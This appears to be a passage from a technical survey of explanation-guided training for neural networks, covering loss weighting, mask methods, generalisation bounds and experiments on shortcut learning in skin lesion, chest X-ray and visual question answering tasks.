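The method uses the model's own gradients to measure which parts of the input matter. If a network already uses the patch in a skin photograph, the patch has large gradients and stays in the altered copy, while parts of the lesion disappear. Training then pushes the network to give the same answer with less of the lesion, which could strengthen the shortcut. The method of Chen and colleagues instead removes the regions that the model uses most.

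### Borrowed and learned masks

In explanation distillation, an already trained model supplies the target explanations for a new one, and the penalty is typically the squared difference between the two models' attributions. The survey by Gao and colleagues describes several versions with different goals. Zeng and colleagues copied the attribution maps of a network trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to cause errors. Singh and colleagues kept each class's map close to the older model's and penalised overlap between the maps for different classes, which improved both the explanations and accuracy. Fernandes and colleagues learned explanations that help a student model reproduce the original model's predictions, and found that these also agreed better with people's explanations.

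A new model trained to match an older model's explanations can also learn the older model's biases. Suppose the older model gives the patch an attribution of 0.7 and the new model gives it 0.2. The penalty is (0.2 − 0.7)² = 0.25, and the new model can remove it only by raising its attribution to 0.7. Gao and colleagues warn that this kind of bias towards context can make the new model perform worse, and that the outcome depends heavily on which older model is used.

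Masks from a general-purpose segmentation model have a similar weakness, because the model segments images without information about the task. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) show a photograph of dogs in which the segmentation mainly covered the surroundings. They trained classifiers with and without an explanation loss based on masks from the Segment Anything Model, using VLCS, a dataset that combines four collections of photographs. The masks lowered accuracy on all four collections, by 0.1 to 2.7 percentage points.

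Their own method, ALIGN, learns the masks during training. A small network, the masker, gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. Its loss is

(p(inside) − p(outside) − 1)² + λ₁ × size of the mask + λ₂ × roughness of the mask

where p(inside) is the classifier's probability for the correct label when it sees only the masked region, and p(outside) is its probability when it sees only the rest. The classifier first trains alone for 200 steps. The two networks then take turns, with the classifier learning from the labels and from an explanation loss that pulls its Grad-CAM map towards the current mask. A further term penalises inconsistent explanations when training blends two images of the same class.

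ALIGN is designed to produce both readable explanations and accurate predictions. Hong and colleagues tested it on VLCS, which combines four image collections, and on Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photographs from four locations. When they trained on one collection or location and tested on another, ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training in 8 of 12 pairings on VLCS but only 6 of 12 on Terra Incognita. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy from 18.8% to 43.0% in one wildlife pairing and lowered it from 54.7% to 42.5% in another. These results are too mixed to support their description of ALIGN as consistently better.

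The masker's loss does not distinguish a lesion from a patch. Suppose the classifier gives "benign" a probability of 0.95 when given only the patch and 0.60 when given only the lesion. The first term of the loss is (0.95 − 0.60 − 1)² = 0.42 for a mask over the patch and (0.60 − 0.95 − 1)² = 1.82 for a mask over the lesion. The masker would therefore learn to select the patch, and the explanation loss would then pull the classifier's heatmap towards it.

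### Tidy explanations of a shortcut

Other regularisers have the same limitation, because an explanation can be sparse, smooth and stable even when the model relies on a shortcut. The lesion model with a Gini coefficient of 0.375 could raise it to 0.75, and so lower its penalty, by relying only on the patch. Because the patch is a solid shape, a heatmap that highlights it can be smooth, and a decision tree can test for it with a single split. In the earlier logistic example, the stability and fidelity penalties on the logit are both zero, however large the patch's weight is.

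Plumb and colleagues likewise distinguish the quality of an explanation, which their method improves, from its content, meaning which features the model uses. They write that changing the content takes domain knowledge of the kind that Ross and colleagues build into their masks.

These penalties can also reduce overfitting, which causes bad predictions even where there are no shortcuts. A network with 118 input columns and 100 training patients will find many columns that match survival by chance, and a penalty that concentrates attribution on a few columns limits how much the network relies on these matches. The survival experiment of Erion and colleagues supports this, since their test patients came from the same population as the training patients and the gain must have come from less overfitting. The patch in the skin photographs is a different problem, because its link with benign lesions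 isn't a chance pattern. A developer who faces both problems can combine masks that rule out the patch with a regulariser that limits chance patterns among the unmarked features.

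## Setting the weights and selecting a model

A developer who has chosen an explanation loss must also set its weight, α. If α is too small, the network keeps using its shortcut, and if α is too large, the network may stop learning the task. Ross and colleagues recommend setting α so that the task loss and the weighted explanation loss have similar orders of magnitude.

### Starting from measured losses

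Suppose a developer trains the skin-lesion network on labels alone for a few passes through the data and then measures both losses on validation photographs. The average task loss is 0.30, and the average explanation loss before weighting is 0.0006. The starting weight is therefore 0.30/0.0006 = 500. Because the rule gives only a rough order of magnitude, the developer also tries 50 and 5,000, as well as 0 for comparison.

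A good value of α in one project is a poor guide to the next. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most of their experiments. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri used a weight of 0.001, a million times smaller, for the same kind of gradient penalty on small drawings. Both weights were chosen to bring the two losses to a similar size. The right value can also depend on small choices in the code. If one program sums the penalty over 50,000 pixels and another averages it, the second needs an α 50,000 times larger to have the same effect.

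The calculated weight also depends on when the measurement is made. Late in training, the task loss might be 0.01, and the same calculation would give a weight of about 17.

A large loss also doesn't always have a strong effect on training. The attention weights on a sentence add up to 1, so if the target is a weight of 1 on each of five highlighted words out of 20, the closest the network can get is 0.2 on each. The mean squared error then can't fall below 0.16, and this part of the loss has no influence on training. The rule of thumb helps find the right range, but the developer still has to compare several loss weights.

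Training can also learn the weights. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a model that classifies prompts and explains its verdicts, with the balance between the two tasks learned alongside the model's other parameters. The usual form of this technique minimises

task loss/(2σ₁²) + explanation loss/(2σ₂²) + ln σ₁ + ln σ₂

The logarithms stop training from shrinking the total by making both σs huge. For fixed losses, the best σ² equals the loss it divides, so losses of 0.30 and 0.0006 get weights of 1.67 and 833. The ratio is again 500, so the technique automates the rule of thumb. But it doesn't take into account whether the model relies on shortcuts, and the weight on the explanation loss keeps growing as that loss approaches zero.

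### When the losses pull in different directions

Even when two losses are equal in size, reducing one can increase the other. For example, if the gradient of the task loss with respect to two network parameters is (2, 1) and the gradient of the weighted explanation loss is (−2, 0), their dot product is 2 × (−2) + 1 × 0 = −4. A negative dot product means that a small gradient descent step on one loss increases the other.

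The optimiser follows the sum of the gradients, (0, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves the parameters by (0, −0.1), which lowers the task loss by about 0.1 and leaves the explanation loss unchanged. Following the task gradient alone would have lowered the task loss by about 0.5. If the developer doubles α, the explanation gradient becomes (−4, 0) and the sum becomes (−2, 1). The step now lowers the explanation loss but raises the task loss by about 0.3.

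The explanation loss is meant to conflict with the task loss to some extent. In the earlier logistic example, it reduced the patch's weight by opposing the task loss. Conflict is harmful when it affects parameters that the network needs for the real evidence, such as those of an early layer that detects edges in both lesions and patches.

### Training in stages

Tao and Shokri partly blame conflicting gradients for the poor results of methods that add the losses together, and alternate between the losses instead. Their network has convolutional layers, which extract features from an image, followed by layers that classify those features. Between the two they insert a mapping layer, which converts the features into a new set of the same shape. Each training step then has two stages:

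1. The network processes the whole image, and the optimiser updates every layer to lower the task loss.
2. The convolutional layers process a copy of the image with everything outside the annotated region blanked out. The optimiser updates only the mapping layer, bringing its output for the whole image closer to the features of the blanked copy.

The second stage rescales each set of features to add up to 1, then measures closeness by KL divergence. This stage needs no explainer, and its gradient never reaches the convolutional layers, so it can't cancel the task gradient there.

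One test used photographs of indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks, two blue birds that differ mainly in beak size, with annotations marking the beak. With 60 training photographs, accuracy averaged 68.4% with labels alone, 74.9% with the gradient penalty and 86.0% with staged training. Tao and Shokri also trained several networks on the same 50 drawings of foxes and cats. Pairs of networks agreed on their predictions for 56% of test images with labels alone and 93% with staged training.

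Staged training reduced the networks' reliance on a shortcut but did not eliminate it. Tao and Shokri added a square to the top left corner of every fox drawing and the top right corner of every cat drawing, then tested on drawings without squares. With 1,000 training images, accuracy was 60.1% with labels alone and 72.8% with staged training. Staged training reached 90.3% when the training images had no squares.

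If only a minority class has annotations, the second stage skips all other images. In the small-dataset tests described earlier, this kept about a fifth of the benefit for triangles and most of it for foxes and cats.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from staging. Tao and Shokri compared their method with a version that calculates both losses before updating. Staged training was 7 to 23 percentage points more accurate in five of nine settings and about the same in the other four. But in both versions the explanation gradient reaches only the mapping layer, so this comparison tests the timing of the updates, not the conflict. Removing the mapping layer, which lets the explanation gradient into the convolutional layers, lowered accuracy in eight of the nine settings. This is better evidence that conflict does harm, although losing a layer could also have lowered accuracy.

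Training in stages doesn't remove the need for tuning either. The second stage has its own learning rate, which has much the same effect as α, and Tao and Shokri raised it tenfold for datasets with shortcuts or unequal classes.

### Putting a ceiling on the explanation loss

Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method can't make a network use only the right reasons, a limitation they attribute to penalising a loss instead of constraining it. The constrained form of the objective is

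minimise the task loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

The developer now chooses the ceiling b, and training finds the weight. It does this with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is never negative. The optimiser lowers

task loss + λ × (explanation loss − b)

and after each step training changes λ by a small multiple of (explanation loss − b). Suppose b is 0.03, the multiple is 10 and the explanation loss is 0.05. Then λ rises by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, and the explanation loss counts for more at the next step. Once the loss is below the ceiling, λ falls again, stopping at zero.

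The final value of λ is the rate at which the task loss would fall as the ceiling was raised. In the logistic example, suppose w₁ is fixed at 0.5 and the constraint w₂² ≤ 0.25 replaces the regulariser. Minimising the task loss then raises w₂ to 0.5, the largest value allowed, where the task loss is 0.313 and λ is 0.27. Raising the ceiling from 0.25 to 0.26 would therefore lower the task loss by about 0.0027. If λ keeps rising without limit during training, the network may be unable to meet the ceiling.

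Choosing b requires knowing how low the explanation loss can go. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, a study of sentiment in short film-review texts, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) first found this minimum by training models on the explanation loss alone. They used the lowest validation value as the validation ceiling and about one and a half times the lowest training value as the training ceiling. They then considered only the checkpoints (saved versions of each model) within 10% of the validation ceiling, and kept the one with the lowest task loss.

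Such a strict ceiling reduced accuracy both in and out of distribution with two of the three explainers. With one of these two, which multiplies each input by its gradient, only about one run in three lowered both losses. A developer who wants a usable classifier might start with a looser ceiling and tighten it.

### What guidance costs in accuracy

Published losses in classification performance range from almost none to clear. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) varied α from 0 to 100 on English and Portuguese posts in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. The table gives some of their results. F1 measures classification, and overlap measures how well the high-attention words match the human rationale, on a scale from 0 to 1.

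| α | English F1 | English overlap | Portuguese F1 | Portuguese overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.671 | 0.019 | 0.903 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.687 | 0.398 | 0.910 | 0.419 |
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.503 | 0.916 | 0.611 |
| 10 | 0.683 | 0.537 | 0.906 | 0.691 |
| 100 | 0.694 | 0.572 | 0.905 | 0.751 |

F1 has no clear trend. With α at 10, it varied by about 0.01 between English runs, so most of the differences in the English column could be due to chance. Meanwhile, the overlap rose from almost none to more than half.

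This is probably because the loss acts on very little of the model. BERT, the English model, has 144 sets of attention weights, called heads, and Eilertsen and colleagues supervised one of them, so the other 143 could stay much the same. Supervising a different head in the same layer gave nearly the same F1 and overlap, as one would expect if the supervised head mainly reproduces the human explanations and has little effect on the predictions.

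The guided model's faithfulness scores are mixed. Removing the words with the most attention lowered its confidence by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for an ordinary BERT in an earlier study, so these words mattered no more to its predictions than to the ordinary model's. They were slightly better at supporting the prediction on their own, with a sufficiency score of −0.013 compared with 0.057.

Raising α may also reduce performance in ways that F1 doesn't show. On Portuguese posts that mention identity groups, the AUC for separating toxic from normal posts fell from 0.920 at α = 0.05 to 0.869 at α = 20. The corresponding AUC for English hardly changed.

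Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) faced a larger trade-off in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*. Their network estimates the activity of each facial action unit (a basic muscle movement, such as lowering the brow) and predicts from these estimates whether the person is in pain. A published formula defines pain intensity using six action units. During training, they set the units' estimates to zero one at a time. The loss requires the pain score to fall by a minimum amount if the unit is in the formula, and to stay the same if it isn't.

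They tested on video frames of 25 people with shoulder pain, each time leaving one person out of training. Agreement between the units the network used and the six in the formula rose from 0.081 to 0.569, about sevenfold, while AUC fell from 0.828 to 0.794, or about 4%. Most of that drop came from using the explanation loss at all. When they raised the weight on the requirement that irrelevant units have no effect from 2 to 8, the share of interventions that met it rose from 32% to 91%, and AUC stayed at about 0.79.

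Here the loss acts on the prediction itself, so the network can't reduce it by changing a heatmap while still relying on a forbidden cue. This probably explains much of the difference in how far accuracy fell, but the two studies also differ in their data, models and accuracy measures.

Ferreira and colleagues made a closer comparison, testing two explainers with the same model and data while varying the weight on the explanation loss from 0 to 100. One explainer was the attention in the last layer, and the other was attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from every layer. Lowering the explanation loss raised the task loss with both explainers, but more with rollout, which constrains more of the model.

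As in the logistic example, the loss in performance also depends on whether the permitted evidence is enough to predict the label. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment it was enough in principle, because the formula that identified the six relevant units also supplied the labels. AUC may have fallen because the network's estimates of those units were noisy and other units had been helping to compensate. If the formula had been wrong, following it would have hurt the network's performance. In a related experiment on emotions, Huynh and colleagues scrambled the list of relevant units, and the network learned to follow the scrambled list.

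A small fall in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the training succeeded. The real evidence may have been an adequate substitute for the shortcut, or the network may have kept using the shortcut.

### Choosing among the trained models

After the tuning run, the developer has four lesion networks and must keep one. The figures in this table are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

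| α | Accuracy on ordinary validation photographs | Accuracy with patches equally common in both classes | Share of attribution on the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 71% | 35% |
| 50 | 91% | 76% | 52% |
| 500 | 89% | 82% | 70% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 77% | 88% |

Selecting by ordinary validation accuracy favours the network with no guidance, because the patches still predict the label in the validation photographs. Even without a known shortcut, selecting this way tends to result in weak guidance. Ferreira and colleagues chose among weights of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 by task loss, and with attention rollout the selected models had an explanation loss of 0.064, twice the achievable 0.032. Because the selection rule avoids strong guidance, a developer might wrongly conclude that guidance has no effect.

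Choosing by the last column would favour the network with α = 5,000, which has the best-looking heatmaps and the worst ordinary accuracy. That column measures the same quantity that training has been increasing. A check with a different explainer is harder to pass by accident, but it may still not identify the most robust model. Across the training runs of Ferreira and colleagues, neither in-distribution accuracy nor plausibility predicted accuracy on other review collections, even when they measured plausibility with an explainer not used in training.

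The middle column is the right measure to use, and it requires photographs in which the shortcut no longer works. Developers who know the shortcut can often make these photographs by painting over the patches or pasting patches beside malignant lesions. If the shortcut is unknown, the best substitute is data from a clinic or camera not used in training, though that data may contain the same shortcut.

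The shifted photographs used to choose α can't also give an unbiased final score, because the α that scores best on them does so partly by luck. Dembinsky and colleagues report gains on the same shifted data they used to select their weights, so the gains are probably somewhat too high. A different selection criterion could also change which method looked best.

Without shifted data, the developer can decide in advance how much ordinary accuracy to give up and take the largest weight within that limit. With a limit of three points, that weight is α = 500 in the table. This keeps the developer from selecting a model with no guidance just because it has the best validation score, but it can't show that the loss of accuracy was worthwhile.

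### What to hold out and record

A sound design holds out three sets of data from training: ordinary validation data to decide when to stop each run, shifted validation data to choose α, and shifted test data that nobody looks at until the end. All images of one patient should be in the same set, because otherwise a network can score well by recognising the patient. Huynh and colleagues separated people in this way but had too few to reserve some for validation, so they compared weights on the same people they used for testing.

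The shifted sets need to be reasonably large. With 200 photographs and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, which is too wide to say confidently which of the two best networks in the middle column is better. With 2,000 photographs, the margin is about 1.8 points.

The total loss is reasonable for deciding when to stop a single run, but not for comparing runs with different loss weights. A network with a task loss of 0.30 and an explanation loss of 0.0004 has a total loss of 0.32 if α is 50 and 0.50 if α is 500, although its behaviour is identical.

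The developer should record the task loss and the explanation loss separately and unweighted, and note whether the code adds or averages them. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* plots the task loss and the weighted explanation loss as separate curves for a chest X-ray model with α = 0.25, beside the task loss of an unguided model.

The record should also include every weight tried, the rule for choosing among them, the number of runs for each weight, and any failed runs. The unguided model should be tuned as much as the guided ones. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of explanations may come only from the extra tuning.

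## Whether accuracy improves

Explanations should reduce the number of labels a model needs, because they rule out models that fit the labels for the wrong reasons. Suppose a hospital table has 1,000 yes-or-no columns. One gives the diagnosis, and the other 999 are filled in by coin flips. A random column has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the diagnoses of five patients, so about 31 wrong columns still fit after five labels, and about one after ten. If a doctor first narrows the table to 20 columns that include the right one, five labels leave 0.6 wrong columns on average, so the doctor's list saves at least five labels.

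More labels could have replaced the list in this case, but not if the table contained a shortcut, such as a column for a ward that holds every patient with the disease and nobody else. So explanations might improve accuracy by reducing the number of labels needed when data are scarce, or by removing a shortcut that will later fail, and evidence for one effect isn't evidence for the other.

### A bound on the error

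The label-saving argument has a formal version in the work of Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*. They treat an explanation as a constraint on the model, such as "the gradient on the patch must be zero", and use an explanation loss to measure how badly the model breaks it. The developer has n labelled examples and k examples with explanations, which needn't have labels. Among the models whose average explanation loss on those k examples is at most τ, training picks the one with the fewest errors on the labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new data is no higher than

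error of the best permitted model + 2 × complexity of the permitted models + 2√(ln(4/δ)/2n)

Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit n labels assigned at random. A set that can fit random labels can also fit chance patterns in real data. The bound without explanations has almost the same form, but its first two terms refer to every model the developer might have trained.

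Explanations shrink the set of permitted models, which lowers variance but can raise bias, a tradeoff that Pukdee and colleagues describe. If an expert forbids an informative feature, the best permitted model is worse than the best model overall, and more data won't fix that.

The k explained examples also add uncertainty, since a model that satisfies the constraint on 20 annotated photographs may violate it on the next one. The full theorem allows for this with a margin, ε. Its complexity term covers models with an explanation loss of up to τ + ε, while its best permitted model is chosen from those with a loss of at most τ − ε. The margin shrinks as k grows, but only if the constraint is a kind that generalises across examples.

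For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues calculated how much an explanation shrinks the set. They assumed that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that the explanation fixes the direction of the model's weights to within some angle. In 100 dimensions, an angle of 30 degrees halves the complexity term. That term is proportional to 1/√n, so with the explanation, a quarter as many labels would give it the same value as without the explanation.

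The result is less encouraging for neural networks with one hidden layer, because the bound improves only if the network's gradient is within 2B/3m of a reference gradient at almost every input. Here m is the number of hidden units and B is the limit on the sum of their absolute output weights. With m = 100 and B = 10, the gradient must be within 0.067 of the reference, which requires far more information than a dermatologist's outline contains.

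The theorem also assumes that the labelled examples, the explained examples and the future cases all come from the same distribution. It therefore covers the example of the doctor's list of 20 columns but not the example of the ward. A skin-lesion network that relies on patches can have a low error rate on photographs like its training data, but the bound doesn't apply to photographs from a clinic that doesn't use patches. Even where the bound applies, lowering it doesn't guarantee a lower error.

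Pukdee and colleagues' experiments fit the theory reasonably well. They trained small networks to reproduce an artificial function and gave them its exact gradient at 20 points. Explanations helped most when labels were few. With enough labels, a method that learned from its own predictions on unlabelled data did just as well without explanations.

They also classified YouTube and Yelp comments, taking explanations from rules of thumb, such as that the word "delicious" suggests a positive review. Their method trains a teacher model that obeys the constraint, and a student that learns from the labels and the teacher. At most of the label counts they tried, this method was more accurate than the alternatives, including a direct penalty like the one Ross and colleagues use. In the artificial task, networks trained with the direct penalty also matched the correct gradients less closely on new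 inputs, which is the problem the margin ε allows for.

### The survey's benchmark

Gao and colleagues compared six methods on four image tasks, using 100 training images per task. Two are the gender and scene tasks from the RES experiments. The other two are detecting whether a person in a portrait wears glasses and whether an X-ray of baggage shows a prohibited item. The table gives each method's accuracy, which is most fairly compared with that of the labels-only network of the same type.

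| Training | Network | Gender | Scene | Glasses | Baggage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | ResNet50 | 0.680 | 0.947 | 0.991 | 0.961 |
| GRADIA | ResNet50 | 0.695 | 0.952 | 0.990 | 0.974 |
| RES | ResNet50 | 0.690 | 0.956 | 0.991 | 0.962 |
| Saliency-guided training | ResNet50 | 0.645 | 0.937 | 0.996 | 0.962 |
| Labels only | VGG16 | 0.637 | 0.953 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| Gradient penalty | VGG16 | 0.624 | 0.953 | 0.994 | 0.950 |
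| CDEP | VGG16 | 0.628 | 0.934 | 0.996 | 0.959 |
| SENN | Its own small network | 0.589 | 0.733 | 0.797 | 0.754 |

On the gender task, GRADIA raised accuracy from 0.680 to 0.695 and AUC from 0.664 to 0.764. The gradient penalty lowered accuracy from 0.637 to 0.624 and AUC from 0.671 to 0.628. Each result comes from three runs, with no measure of the variation between them. The test set has 700 images, so GRADIA's accuracy gain is about ten more correct answers, and each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The ranking of the methods also differs between experiments. RES-G was 1.3 points more accurate than GRADIA in the original RES experiments on this task, but here GRADIA is half a point ahead of RES.

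GRADIA's AUC gain is too large to dismiss so easily, but the AUC figures need some caution. The labels-only VGG16 has an accuracy of 0.996 on the glasses task, where the two classes are about equal in size. That implies an AUC of at least 0.99, but the published figure is 0.864.

The biggest improvements in accuracy are on the baggage X-rays, where VGG16 gained 3.3 points from the gradient penalty and 4.2 from CDEP. The test set has 5,298 images, so sampling error is small. However, the network trained only on labels already ranked the images almost as well, with an AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.995 for the gradient penalty and 0.992 for CDEP. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore come from a better cut-off between "prohibited" and "safe", which a developer can adjust without explanations.

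The two methods that need no annotations did poorly. Saliency-guided training, which hides the features with the smallest gradients, lost 3.5 points on the gender task and 1.0 on the scene task, and gained half a point or less on the other two. SENN, which penalises unstable explanations, came last on all four. But SENN used its own simple network, while the other methods started from large pre-trained ones, so this comparison is weak evidence about the penalty.

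Weak baselines make the text results look more impressive. On film reviews, three models without rationales scored 0.516 (barely better than guessing), 0.622 and 0.756, and the best model with rationales scored 0.834. Zaidan and colleagues' linear classifier had already reached 88.5% without rationales in 2007. With baselines this weak, almost any change to the training might help.

Most of the guided text models also differ in design, because they first select words or sentences and then classify the text from that selection. The gains are smaller on the two larger datasets, MultiRC (24,000 training examples) and FEVER (98,000). On these, guided models beat labels-only models built from the same components by one to five points.

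Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test on text in *ER-TEST*, adding an explanation loss to classifiers for two tasks. They call this "explanation regularization", although it uses human rationales. They tested the classifiers in-distribution and on three kinds of unfamiliar data: other datasets for the same task; contrast sets, in which someone edits a real example so that its meaning changes, for instance from "one dog" to "three dogs"; and artificial sentences that test a particular ability, such as handling negation or typing errors.

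The explanation loss made little difference on data similar to the training data but could produce large gains on unfamiliar data, even with few rationales. A general list of relevant words, applied to every example, could also help. Joshi and colleagues found that annotators improved accuracy on unfamiliar data more by providing rationales than by spending the same time on more labels. If this pattern is general, the survey's benchmark measured accuracy where gains are hardest to find, because its training and test examples come from the same collections.

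### Chest X-rays with and without a shortcut

Researchers can separate the effect of a shortcut from the effect of the task by building two versions of the same dataset. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) did this with chest X-rays in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. Their first task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections. In the shifted version, 90% of the positive training images came from one collection and 90% of the positive test images came from the other. A network that learned to recognise the collection would do well in training and badly in testing. In the other version, both collections supplied equal numbers of positive images in training and testing.

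The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest. The annotations were boxes around the signs of pneumonia. For the heart task, the researchers used the same circle for every image, which excluded the edges, where the two collections visibly differed.

They compared several ways of using the masks. GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask, like the method of Ross and colleagues, but takes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask in a copy of each image, and penalises the distance between the network's internal features for the copy and the original. An adversarial version trains a second network to tell the two sets of features apart, and trains the first network to make them hard to distinguish. The simplest method trains on the shuffled copies alone.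 The table gives the AUC on test images, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Heart, shifted | Heart, not shifted | Pneumonia, shifted | Pneumonia, not shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
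| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

With the shift, most of the methods helped, and some helped a great deal on pneumonia. The ordinary network's AUC there was 0.20, far worse than guessing, because the shortcut now pointed to the wrong answer. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68. GradMask raised it only to 0.49, about the same as guessing, so it stopped the shortcut from misleading the network but didn't produce a useful pneumonia detector.

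Without the shift, no method raised the AUC by more than 0.01, and three of the five lowered it substantially on pneumonia. ActDiff also had a low average AUC on the heart task, but its results varied so much between runs that a few complete failures may explain it. The gradient penalties barely lowered the AUC.

The reported gains under shift are probably somewhat larger than developers would see in practice. Viviano and colleagues chose their settings using validation images with the same reversed shortcut as the test images, and few developers will have such images for a shortcut they don't know about.

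The researchers had expected better accuracy to come with better heatmaps. They measured the overlap between the highest-scoring pixels and the mask, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). On shifted pneumonia images, ActDiff more than tripled the AUC while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. On heart images without the shift, GradMask raised the overlap from 0.42 to 0.48 but left the AUC almost unchanged. Across the training runs, overlap and AUC were not positively related in either X-ray task.

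The relationship was clear on artificial images, where the network had to tell one cross from two and a small box in a bottom corner revealed the answer. The box sat in a known place outside the mask. But a change of hospital or X-ray direction can alter the whole image, including the part inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the causes of poor generalisation may not always have a location, in which case neither a mask nor a heatmap can show where they are. They also note that their samples were small and their shifts were large.

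### Random cues

Even a large gain under shift doesn't prove that the human annotations caused it. The best-known control experiment is in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020). It uses VQA-CPv2, a set of questions about photographs in which the usual answers differ between training and testing. Among yes-or-no questions, for instance, "no" is more common in training and "yes" in testing. The UpDn model learns the training frequencies, and its accuracy falls from 84.0% in training to 40.1% in testing.

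Two methods seemed to fix this by making the model rely on the right part of the image. HINT penalises the model when its gradients rank image regions differently from people's importance scores. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the region that most affects the correct answer affects a wrong answer even more. Both train only on questions that have annotations, which for HINT is 9% of the dataset. In Shrestha and colleagues' runs, HINT raised test accuracy to 48.2% and SCR raised it to 49.1%.

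They then gave both methods bad cues. In one version they inverted the human scores, so that the model had to attend to the regions people considered irrelevant. In another they gave each region a random score. In a third they drew new random scores on every pass through the data, so there was nothing consistent to learn.

| Cues | HINT, test accuracy (%) | SCR, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
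| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

None of the differences between cues was statistically significant. Any two versions of a method were both right or both wrong on at least 89% of the questions.

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss acts as a general regulariser. In their account, it makes the model fit the training data less closely and rely less on how common each answer was. Training accuracy fell by 8 to 10 points with human cues. On VQAv2, human cues lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. This drop is consistent with their account, because answer frequencies in VQAv2 are the same in training and testing, so relying on them helps.

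The breakdown by question type also supports this reading. HINT with human cues raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, and random cues raised it to about 67%. On questions answered with a number, which often require finding and counting objects, human cues raised accuracy only from 12.0% to 13.8%. On all other questions, the gain was 0.3 points.

If forgetting causes the improvement, a penalty that uses no information about images should work too. Shrestha and colleagues tried one that pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero, whether or not the answer is right. The penalty is −ln(1 − 0.9) = 2.30 for a score of 0.9 and 0.69 for a score of 0.5, so it penalises confident answers most. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training questions raised test accuracy to 48.9%, and it reduced accuracy on VQAv2 less than HINT or SCR did.

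The human cues did raise the rank correlation between HINT's gradients and people's scores from 0.01 to 0.10, compared with 0.05 for fixed random cues, but this is still very weak. For 70% of the model's correct answers, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant ones. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the gains from HINT and SCR didn't come from better use of the image, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a method did make the model use the right regions.

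### Replies to the random-cue experiment

One reply to this criticism is that VisFIS does need real annotations, since it loses its gains when they are random. In the same experiments, though, Ying and colleagues found no significant benefit from HINT or SCR over training without annotations, which supports the criticism of those two methods.

Reich and Schultz object instead to the conditions of such experiments. If the object detector has missed the cat, no training method can direct the model's attention to it. The gaps in the training data described earlier also affect the tests. In their shifted GQA test, only 26% of the questions came with all the relevant objects correctly identified. Questions that cannot be grounded dilute the effect of guidance in both training and testing. If guidance raised accuracy by six points on that 26% and had no effect on the rest, overall accuracy would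 rise by only about 1.6 points.

The table gives accuracy on the shifted test questions that had all the relevant objects, with and without the corrected training inputs and content-matched annotations described earlier.

| Guidance | Original training inputs (%) | Corrected training inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 62.5 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 64.3 |
| Attention loss | 55.3 | 66.2 |
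| VisFIS | 57.6 | 68.8 |

HINT and the attention loss slightly reduced accuracy with the original inputs, but all four methods improved it with the corrected ones. The attention loss gained 3.6 points, although earlier researchers had dismissed it as ineffective. Better cues, matched by content instead of location alone, added more than two points for VisFIS and the attention loss, but less than one for HINT and SCR, the methods that Shrestha and colleagues had tested. The larger gains are hard to explain if the loss is only a general regulariser.

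The same results do not rule out a general effect of the regulariser, however. On the full shifted test, VisFIS with corrected inputs gained 3.3 points. Its gain of 6.3 points on the 26% of questions with complete evidence accounts for only about half of that. The other questions must have gained about 2.2 points on average, even though their evidence was incomplete or wrong. Partial evidence might explain some of this, but so might a general effect of the kind Shrestha and colleagues describe.

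The corrections also did not consistently help on VQA-HAT, where image descriptions are sparser and questions depend more on common sense. Better grounding may not help with such questions, or the descriptions may be too poor to correct the inputs properly.

Another reply is that the tests may not measure whether a model uses the right objects. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found that most correct answers on four popular shifted tests, including VQA-CPv2, didn't depend on the relevant objects. On one test based on GQA, UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, and about two-thirds of those answers were badly grounded. If a model can answer correctly without using the relevant objects, training it to use them may not raise its score. Human and random cues could then give the same accuracy on VQA-CPv2 even if human cues improved the model's use of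 images.

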